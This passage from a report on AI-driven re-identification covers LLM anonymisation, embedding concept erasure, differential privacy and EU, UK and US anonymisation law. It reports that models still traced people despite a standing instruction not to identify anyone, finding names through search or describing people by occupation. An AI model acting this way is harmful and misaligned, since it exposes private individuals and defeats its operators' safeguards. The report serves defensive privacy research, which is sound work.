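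Not all of the remaining 41.6% is leakage, because a model can be right by guessing a common answer. If someone writes about lipstick, for example, "female" is a good guess even when nothing else in the text reveals the writer's sex. The method was better at removing precise facts than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker could still name the right country in 46.1% of cases but the right city in only 1.3%.

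Fifty people rated how well anonymised versions of synthetic comments preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The versions scored 0.79 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool scored 0.47, because it leaves gaps where the masked words were. Rewriting did better than masking on both privacy and meaning, but each extra round lost some meaning.

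People who do not want to send private text to an AI company can run the procedure on their own computer. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B, a freely downloadable model, did nearly as well as GPT-4. But with smaller local models, the rewritten text can lose most of its usefulness, according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025).

### Does the protection survive a stronger model?

GPT-4 did both the rewriting and the final guessing, so it might have missed the same clues twice. Staab and colleagues therefore repeated the guessing with other models of the time, including Claude 3 Opus. The results agreed closely for four rounds, but in the fifth, testing with GPT-4 overestimated the protection by about four percentage points.

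In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) ran a harder test with newer models that could search the web. They used 53 of the interviews Anthropic had published, each of which an earlier agent had linked to a particular person or a small group. They anonymised the interviews in several ways and gave them to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. To measure how useful the anonymised interviews remained, they checked how often a reader could still connect a fact about the interviewee's background with something the interviewee had said.

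| Method | Interviews traced, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab's guess-and-rewrite method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, Li's method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The ranges cover the three attacking models and, for AURA, different versions of the method. Staab's method still prevented most identifications, even by the newer models. But it was designed to hide eight attributes, and an interview can identify someone through other details, such as a research project. AURA uses a web-searching agent to find which details in each interview could identify the person. It then replaces only the risky passages, which helps preserve the rest.

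Wen and Li's results show how much the success of removal depends on the attacker. They trained a small model to find the passages that had helped earlier attackers, then deleted those passages. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, traced 11.2% of the edited transcripts, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, traced 50.3%. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new, so progress over those 15 months explains only part of the gap. Still, testing only with the weaker model would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than four.

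### Disguising a writer's style

Removing a writer's age and home town from a text may not hide who wrote it. Zhang and Zhang had their authorship agent explain which features identified a journalist, and then had a model rewrite the article to change those features. The agent's F1 score for recognising one journalist's work fell from 0.827 to 0.561, which is close to chance. An ordinary paraphrase lowered the score only to 0.762, probably because it kept much of the sentence structure.

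The researchers checked that the rewritten articles stayed close to the original meaning, but they did not test a stronger attacker or one that knew about the rewriting. More recent tests by Desai and colleagues with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that changing the style helps much less when the subject matter also identifies the author.

Most tests of rewriting use one text at a time, but an account may contain hundreds. Ten independent posts that each favour the true author by only 2 to 1 together give odds of about 1,000 to 1. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) addresses this problem by selecting rewrites for a whole bundle of texts.

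### Erasing an attribute from an embedding

Hospitals sometimes share embeddings instead of images, and they can try to remove an attribute from the embeddings mathematically. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives the smallest change that hides an attribute from every linear classifier, meaning one that multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Their method relies on averages. If women and men have the same average embedding, any weighted sum of the embedding's values also has the same average for both groups. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier predicting sex from the embedding then cannot have a lower average error than one that ignores the embedding, under any of the standard (convex) measures of error. They also prove that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better.

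LEACE first rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. It then removes the direction in which the groups' averages differ and reverses the rescaling. As a formula, it replaces each embedding *x* with

*x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average embedding, *W* does the rescaling, *W*⁺ reverses it, and *P* picks out the direction to remove. For an attribute with two values, such as sex in most medical records, this removes only one direction out of hundreds.

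Belrose and colleagues used the method to erase gender from embeddings of short biographies. A linear classifier could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

A nonlinear classifier can still succeed, because groups with equal averages may differ in other ways. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every man, +1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, and ranking people by this number gives an AUC of 0.5, but ranking them by its square gives an AUC of 1.0.

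*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on photographs of celebrities. The researchers used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the embeddings of four image models. On new photographs, linear classifiers detected the erased attributes with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The linear scores were slightly above 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the erasure.

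Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report progress with a method that removes nonlinear traces gradually, so users can see how much useful information they lose at each stage. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

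#### When the attribute is tied to a disease

Erasing an attribute can make a diagnosis less accurate if the attribute and the disease often occur together. A study by He and colleagues examined 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted the embeddings to show whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

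LEACE gives images with and without a tube the same average on every weighted sum, including one that detects collapsed lungs. Suppose the disease normally raises this score by 1 point. The average would be 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. To make the averages equal, LEACE could lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77 points relative to the others. A sick patient with a tube would then score only 0.23 points above a healthy patient without one. The tube would also remain detectable, because two patients with the same diagnosis would differ by 0.77 points if only one had a tube.

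Both effects appeared in the real data. The AUC for detecting a collapsed lung with a linear classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect a chest tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before the erasure.

Some loss of accuracy might be welcome if the classifier had been using the tube as a shortcut, but the linear classifier also became worse at detecting the disease in patients without tubes, where its AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.808. The overall accuracy of a small neural network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897.

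A version of LEACE developed by He and colleagues removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. It kept the linear AUC for the disease at 0.865 and hid the tubes about as well as ordinary LEACE. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can still guess better than chance which patients had a tube, and no change to the embeddings can prevent that.

### What differential privacy protects

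Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised calculation *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

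With *ε* = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A hospital publishing how many of its patients smoke can meet this limit by adding random noise to the count. The published figure would typically be off by about 10, which hardly matters for 10,000 patients but would make a count of 20 nearly useless.

Dwork illustrates the limits of this protection with a smoker who takes part in a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that he smokes raises his premiums. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so the guarantee of differential privacy still holds. As He and colleagues put it, the definition permits inferences about a person that follow from statistics about the population.

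Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but not the people the model is later used on. Most of the unexpected inferences from images are about this second group. For example, a network trained with differential privacy on other people's retinas can still predict a new patient's sex from a retinal photograph.

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful database can guarantee this. Any release that teaches people something can reveal a private fact when combined with the right outside knowledge. Suppose someone knows only that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals her height, even if she is not in the data.

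Researchers have also applied differential privacy to text by choosing replacement words partly at random. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) warns that the resulting text can be unnatural and much less useful. When Li and colleagues tried such a method on the 53 interviews with *ε* = 10 per word, the attackers traced none of them, but none of the useful content survived either. At *ε* = 140, 59.3% of the content survived and the attackers traced between 4 and 10 interviews. Even the stricter setting gives a weak formal guarantee, since it allows one word to change the probability of a result by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The interviews were safe at that setting because the text had lost its useful content.

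### What refusals can prevent

AI companies can leave the data unchanged and train their chatbots to refuse to identify people or work out where a photograph was taken. This can stop a curious acquaintance or an impulsive stalker who would not look for another tool. But models don't refuse reliably. Li and colleagues observed no refusals when they asked three commercial models to identify the people in their interviews.

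Wen and Li tested a related safeguard, a standing instruction not to identify anyone. Average success on the 143 transcripts fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text itself produced. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, never named anyone. Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of the 143 cases and was right slightly more often than without the instruction.

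The instruction affected the models' answers more than their searches. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its search had already found it. In 58%, the answer still described the person, for example by occupation and institution. Counting only the names in the answers would therefore overstate the protection.

A company's safeguards also don't apply to other companies' models. Two of the five most successful set-ups in Wen and Li's main test used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. The models' developers cannot monitor downloaded copies or change how they behave. Three downloadable models could identify between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without searching the web, so restricting search engines would not be enough to prevent this.

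Refusals can also hinder protection, because Staab's method requires a model that will guess a writer's attributes. People who want to check what their own posts reveal need such a model too.

### Withholding the data

The most reliable protection is not to release the data. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier research on anonymised tables, such as lists of film ratings, found no other defence that generally worked. They argue that people should now reconsider releasing ordinary text too.

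Withholding a whole dataset to protect a few people can keep a lot of data from researchers. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection and found convincing matches for 43 interviewees, or 3.4%. Keeping the collection private would have protected those people, and any others whom later models may identify, but outside researchers would have had none of the interviews. Withdrawing the data now would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

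Restricting access to the data is a compromise. Only approved researchers can use the New Zealand hospital's X-rays, and He and colleagues recommend access limits and data-use agreements where nonlinear attacks are a concern. Wen and Li are keeping their transcripts private and building a service that would let others run tests on them. These limits reduce the number of people who can misuse the data, but they depend on the honesty of those who get access.

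They also make research harder to check. Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles they studied, so they repeated their main experiments on synthetic comments that other teams can use. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent and its exact prompts to prevent misuse, which makes their results harder to reproduce. Hospitals had shared large collections of X-rays, which helped researchers discover that the images reveal race. If hospitals stopped sharing them, outsiders would have fewer chances to discover what else the images reveal.

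Lermen and colleagues point out that the text that exposes people in online communities is also what makes those communities valuable. Someone with a rare disease may want to tell other patients which symptoms came first, which hospital recognised them and how the treatment affected their work. Leaving out those details would make the writer harder to identify, but would leave other patients with little they could use.

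## How should privacy assessments treat inferences that are not yet possible?

An organisation that shares data about people has to judge what others could learn from the data. EU and UK law requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the measures against them, if the planned use is likely to put people at high risk. Data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so an organisation that wants to publish a dataset usually tries to show that nobody can identify the people in it. It can test only the identification methods it knows about, but copies of the dataset may still be in use when much stronger models exist.

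### What the current tests assume

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people in them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The EU's Court of Justice has mostly explained what this phrase excludes, namely methods that are impossible or illegal, or that take disproportionate time, money or labour.

The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, turned this standard into three more specific questions in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014): whether someone could single out a person's record, link it to other records about the same person, or infer facts about that person.

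The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), drafted an update in July 2026. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a dataset passes if nobody's record has a unique combination of values, nobody can link records to other information about the same person, and the data allow no "specific and meaningful" inference about anyone. A dataset that fails may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to analyse it further. The EDPB took comments until 30 October. The guidelines will replace the 2014 Opinion once they are final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

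The UK's Information Commissioner's Office asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" who starts with no inside knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, searches the internet and public records, and may question people who know more. The standard intruder has no specialist skills or equipment and does not commit crimes.

US health-data law offers two ways to de-identify patient data, which *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) compares with the European approach. A hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and full-face photographs, as long as it doesn't actually know that someone could identify patients from the rest. Under official guidance, knowing about re-identification studies doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge. Alternatively, a statistical expert can determine that the risk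 of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small" and document the reasons.

Each test depends on someone's beliefs about what is possible:

| Test | What someone has to assume |
|---|---|
| EU: means reasonably likely to be used | Which methods exist, what they cost and how they will develop |
| EU: singling out, linking and inference | Which facts someone can extract from the data |
| UK: motivated intruder | What a competent person can do without special skills |
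| US: removing listed identifiers | Which details identify people, as regulators saw it around 2000 |
| US: expert determination | Which methods the recipient could use |

The UK's imaginary intruder becomes more dangerous as tools improve, even if the definition stays the same. Someone with no training in investigation can now use an AI agent like the one Lermen and colleagues tested. The US list does not adjust to better tools. It allows a hospital to keep each patient's sex and, for anyone under 90, their age, so the hospital has no reason to check whether an image reveals either.

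#### How far ahead an assessor has to look

The GDPR standard includes what the EDPB calls "reasonably foreseeable technological developments". The Board expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends safety margins to allow for this. It also warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

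A safety margin works best for a known method that is getting cheaper. In 2016, nobody could have been expected to foresee that neural networks would recognise a person's sex from a retinal photograph. But after a decade of such discoveries, an assessor can foresee that rich data such as images will probably reveal something new, even if they can't predict what it will be.

Under the draft guidelines, anonymous data count as personal again if identification becomes likely enough, and whoever processes them is then accountable. The Board calls periodic reassessment good practice, but does not expect organisations to redo assessments made under the 2014 Opinion. The Working Party had already warned in that Opinion that anonymisation was not a "one-off exercise".

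A single failure can also affect a whole dataset, because the Board considers a dataset anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If the matches that Wen and Li found in Anthropic's interviews are right, the whole collection would count as personal data under the draft unless its holder separated out the identifiable interviews.

### How the law treats the inferred fact

Once someone infers a fact about an identified person, that fact is personal data too. The EDPB gives the example of the statement that green is a popular colour, which is not personal data. If someone infers from it that a person called Connor likes green, that conclusion is personal data.

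To decide whether an inference counts against a dataset, the Board suggests removing one person's record, repeating the anonymisation and checking whether the inference still works. If it does, it came from knowledge about the population. For example, a bank may learn from old loan records which kinds of customer fail to repay, and apply this to a new applicant. The inference could harm the applicant, but it does not make the old records personal data. Similarly, the draft test would not count it against the publisher of retinal photographs if someone trained a network on them and used it on other patients. Differential privacy does not protect against these inferences either.

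#### Facts that reveal sensitive traits

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal sensitive traits such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection covers data that reveal such a trait indirectly. A Lithuanian law required people in certain public roles to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Some included the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such a name counted as processing sensitive data.

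Any reader could have made the deduction in that case. If the ruling also covers everything that a model can deduce, the category will grow as models gain new abilities. A trained network can identify race from chest X-rays, and models can predict political orientation from faces to some extent. Privacy International warns that models can turn an ordinary photograph into sensitive personal information. A rule that treated nearly all photographs as sensitive would be hard to follow, and regulators could not enforce it evenly. Courts could limit it to inferences that someone intends to draw or that are reliable enough, but then an organisation might escape the rule because it had not tested its data.

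#### The same data in different hands

In September 2025 the Court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The Court held that such data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. However, the SRB had a duty to tell the shareholders and creditors which organisations would receive their comments, because the data were personal for the SRB when it collected them.

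This makes the recipient's abilities part of the legal test. A company might receive data that it cannot link to anyone, then subscribe to a better model that can make the link. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes a related difficulty with genetic data. Even if a dataset is kept from patients' relatives, someone else could still use the relatives' genetic information to identify a patient.

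#### Banning an inference or requiring reasons for it

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by biometric data (data about the body or behaviour, such as facial images) to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets and some police work. The EU simplified parts of the Act in June 2026 but kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

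A company that sold a system for inferring people's politics from their faces would probably break this ban, but one that inferred their politics from forum comments would not, because text is not biometric data. The list also omits sex, age and health. The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it does little to stop a stalker.

In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University proposed a broader "right to reasonable inferences". It would cover inferences that are hard to verify, are used for important decisions, and either invade privacy or could damage a reputation. An organisation would have to show in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

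With this right, nobody has to predict an inference when the data are released, because the duty begins when an organisation wants to use the inference, even if the ability to make it is new. Companies may object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss. The accuracy requirement would help only people who are labelled falsely, so those labelled correctly would have to rely on the other two requirements. A right aimed at formal decisions would also not cover an acquaintance who asks a chatbot where a photograph was taken.

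### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under one of the changes, information would not have counted as personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states opposed this from February 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position kept the existing definition and, according to White, added standards for pseudonymisation.

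The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before the three institutions can negotiate. *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy. Parliament then paused its talks because its largest group, the EPP, was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The old definition therefore still applied in early December 2026.

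The outcome matters more for private transfers than for public releases. If a hospital sends coded records to one company, the definition may determine whether the company has to follow the GDPR. If the hospital puts the records on a public website, anyone can download them, including people who can identify the patients.

### A retinal release in 2016 and 2026

Suppose that in 2016 a European hospital wants to publish 50,000 retinal photographs, one per patient, from its screening for diabetic eye disease. Each comes with a grade for the severity of the disease. The GDPR did not apply until 2018, but the hospital writes an impact assessment anyway. It removes names, dates, ages and sex. The table compares its answers with those it might give ten years later:

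| Line of the assessment | Answer in 2016 | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | Removed | Removed |
| Singling out | Each eye has a distinctive pattern of vessels, but the pattern does not give a name | The same |
| Linking | Possible for someone with another photograph of the same eye | The same, but more clinics and opticians may have one |
| Inference | The photographs show eye disease and nothing else about the patient | Networks can infer sex and approximate age, and to a lesser extent smoking and blood pressure. Other attributes are unknown |
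| Withdrawal | Impossible after download | Impossible after download |

The line on inference was already wrong in 2016, because the photographs contained information about sex even though nobody had extracted it. The assessor had described what ophthalmologists could see as if it were everything the photographs contained. The hospital had also deleted ages and sexes as a protective measure, but this was weaker than it looked because a network could partly restore them.

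The error would probably not have identified anyone by itself. At the accuracy Poplin and colleagues reported, a network's estimates of age and sex supply between 1.5 and 2 bits of information, while singling out one of 50,000 patients takes 15.6 bits. Someone looking for a particular 57-year-old woman could rule out about two-thirds of the photographs, leaving roughly 17,000. In a release of 50 patients, about 17 would remain, and a little outside knowledge might be enough to find her.

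Linking is the larger risk in this example. An optician with another photograph of the patient's eye might match the two and learn the severity of her disease. The EDPB considers linking less likely for bodily measurements that vary over time, but the pattern of vessels in a retina is fairly stable. The hospital could therefore have foreseen this risk in 2016 without knowing anything about neural networks.

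#### What would have caught the error

Before publishing, the hospital could have tested whether the photographs revealed each attribute in its records, as the Mount Sinai team later did with tissue slides. It would have trained a network on 40,000 photographs to predict each patient's sex, age, smoking and blood pressure, and tested it on the other 10,000. Suitable networks existed, and Google was already training them to detect diabetic eye disease. Later networks detected some signal for sex after training on only two or three thousand photographs, so the hospital would very likely have found that signal with 40,000.

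Asking a chatbot would not have been an adequate substitute, even years later, because the vision-language models in the *LMOD+* benchmark could not reliably identify a patient's sex from such photographs. An assessor who relied on one would have made the same mistake as an assessor who relied on an ophthalmologist in 2016.

A better entry would have read: "Ophthalmologists see only eye disease in these photographs. In June 2016 we trained networks to predict the attributes we record, with the results below. We could not test other attributes." The last sentence matters because even this procedure would have missed any illness the hospital had not recorded. The hospital could have limited that risk only by controlling how people accessed the photographs.

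### Rules for reassessment and their costs

The hospital should record which models it tested, when, with what tools and on how many people. This takes perhaps an hour, and without the record nobody can later tell whether a new model makes the result out of date. The EDPB also wants organisations to document their tests and keep the records after anonymising the data.

**Organisations should reopen a privacy assessment when stronger models appear.** The GDPR requires a review of an impact assessment at least when the risk changes. But a hospital that considers its published data anonymous may believe the GDPR no longer applies to the data, so nobody checks whether the risk has changed. The hospital should therefore name someone to check.

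Reviewing every dataset after every model release would take too much staff time. If a hospital has 200 datasets, a new leading model appears each month and each review takes two days, the reviews would take 4,800 working days a year, or about 22 full-time staff. Reviewing each dataset once a year would need fewer than two. The hospital could add an early review when a small automatic test shows a clear jump in what models can infer, or when researchers report a new inference from the same type of data. Poplin's paper would have triggered an early review of the retinal photographs in 2017.

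Assessors can run current models on a sample of the data. Testing 200 people would cost $800 at Lermen's upper figure of $4 per profile. By comparison, Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million because its "anonymised" data were not anonymous, according to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026).

If models identify none of the *n* people in a sample, the share they could identify in the full dataset could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For a sample of 200, that is 1.5%, or 150 people in a dataset of 10,000. A sample of 100 from Anthropic's 1,250 interviews would have had about a 3% chance of including none of the 43 people whom Wen and Li traced. Testing everyone in a small dataset is feasible and avoids this problem.

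**If public data cannot be withdrawn, a privacy assessment should assume that models will improve.** Even a small yearly risk adds up while the data stay public. If, for illustration, there is a 5% chance each year that someone discovers a harmful inference from a dataset, the chance of at least one such discovery over 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

An evaluator can partly imitate a future model by giving a current one help, such as a short list of possible answers. Gloire and Mitra found that models could pick a paper's author from a short list even when they could not name the author unaided. If a model can identify patients or writers from a list of 20 candidates, a stronger one may soon be able to do so from a much longer list. Testing an older model as well gives a rough idea of how fast the risk is growing.

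This rule has the most serious drawbacks, because for any protection, a cautious assessor can imagine a future model that defeats it. Hospitals might then publish nothing, and patients would lose the benefits of the research. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026) also objects that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, organisations will go on processing personal data under heavier and more opaque procedures. The rule therefore makes most sense for detailed data about lasting traits, such as retinal photographs or genomes, and is unnecessary for a table of average waiting times.

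**Access that the hospital can withdraw is preferable.** Researchers could analyse the photographs on the hospital's computers without downloading them. If someone discovered a harmful inference, the hospital could end access or change the terms. A contract that requires deletion of copies is weaker, because recipients may ignore it. The EDPB does not treat such a contract as equal to a legal ban, and wants protective measures to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable.

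The hospital has to pay for the computers and for staff to vet applicants, and independent researchers may find it harder to get access. The hospital can reduce this difficulty by publishing a small set of photographs from patients who consent, so that outsiders can develop their methods before applying for the full collection. It also has to check what researchers take away, including trained models, since attackers can sometimes extract personal data from such models.
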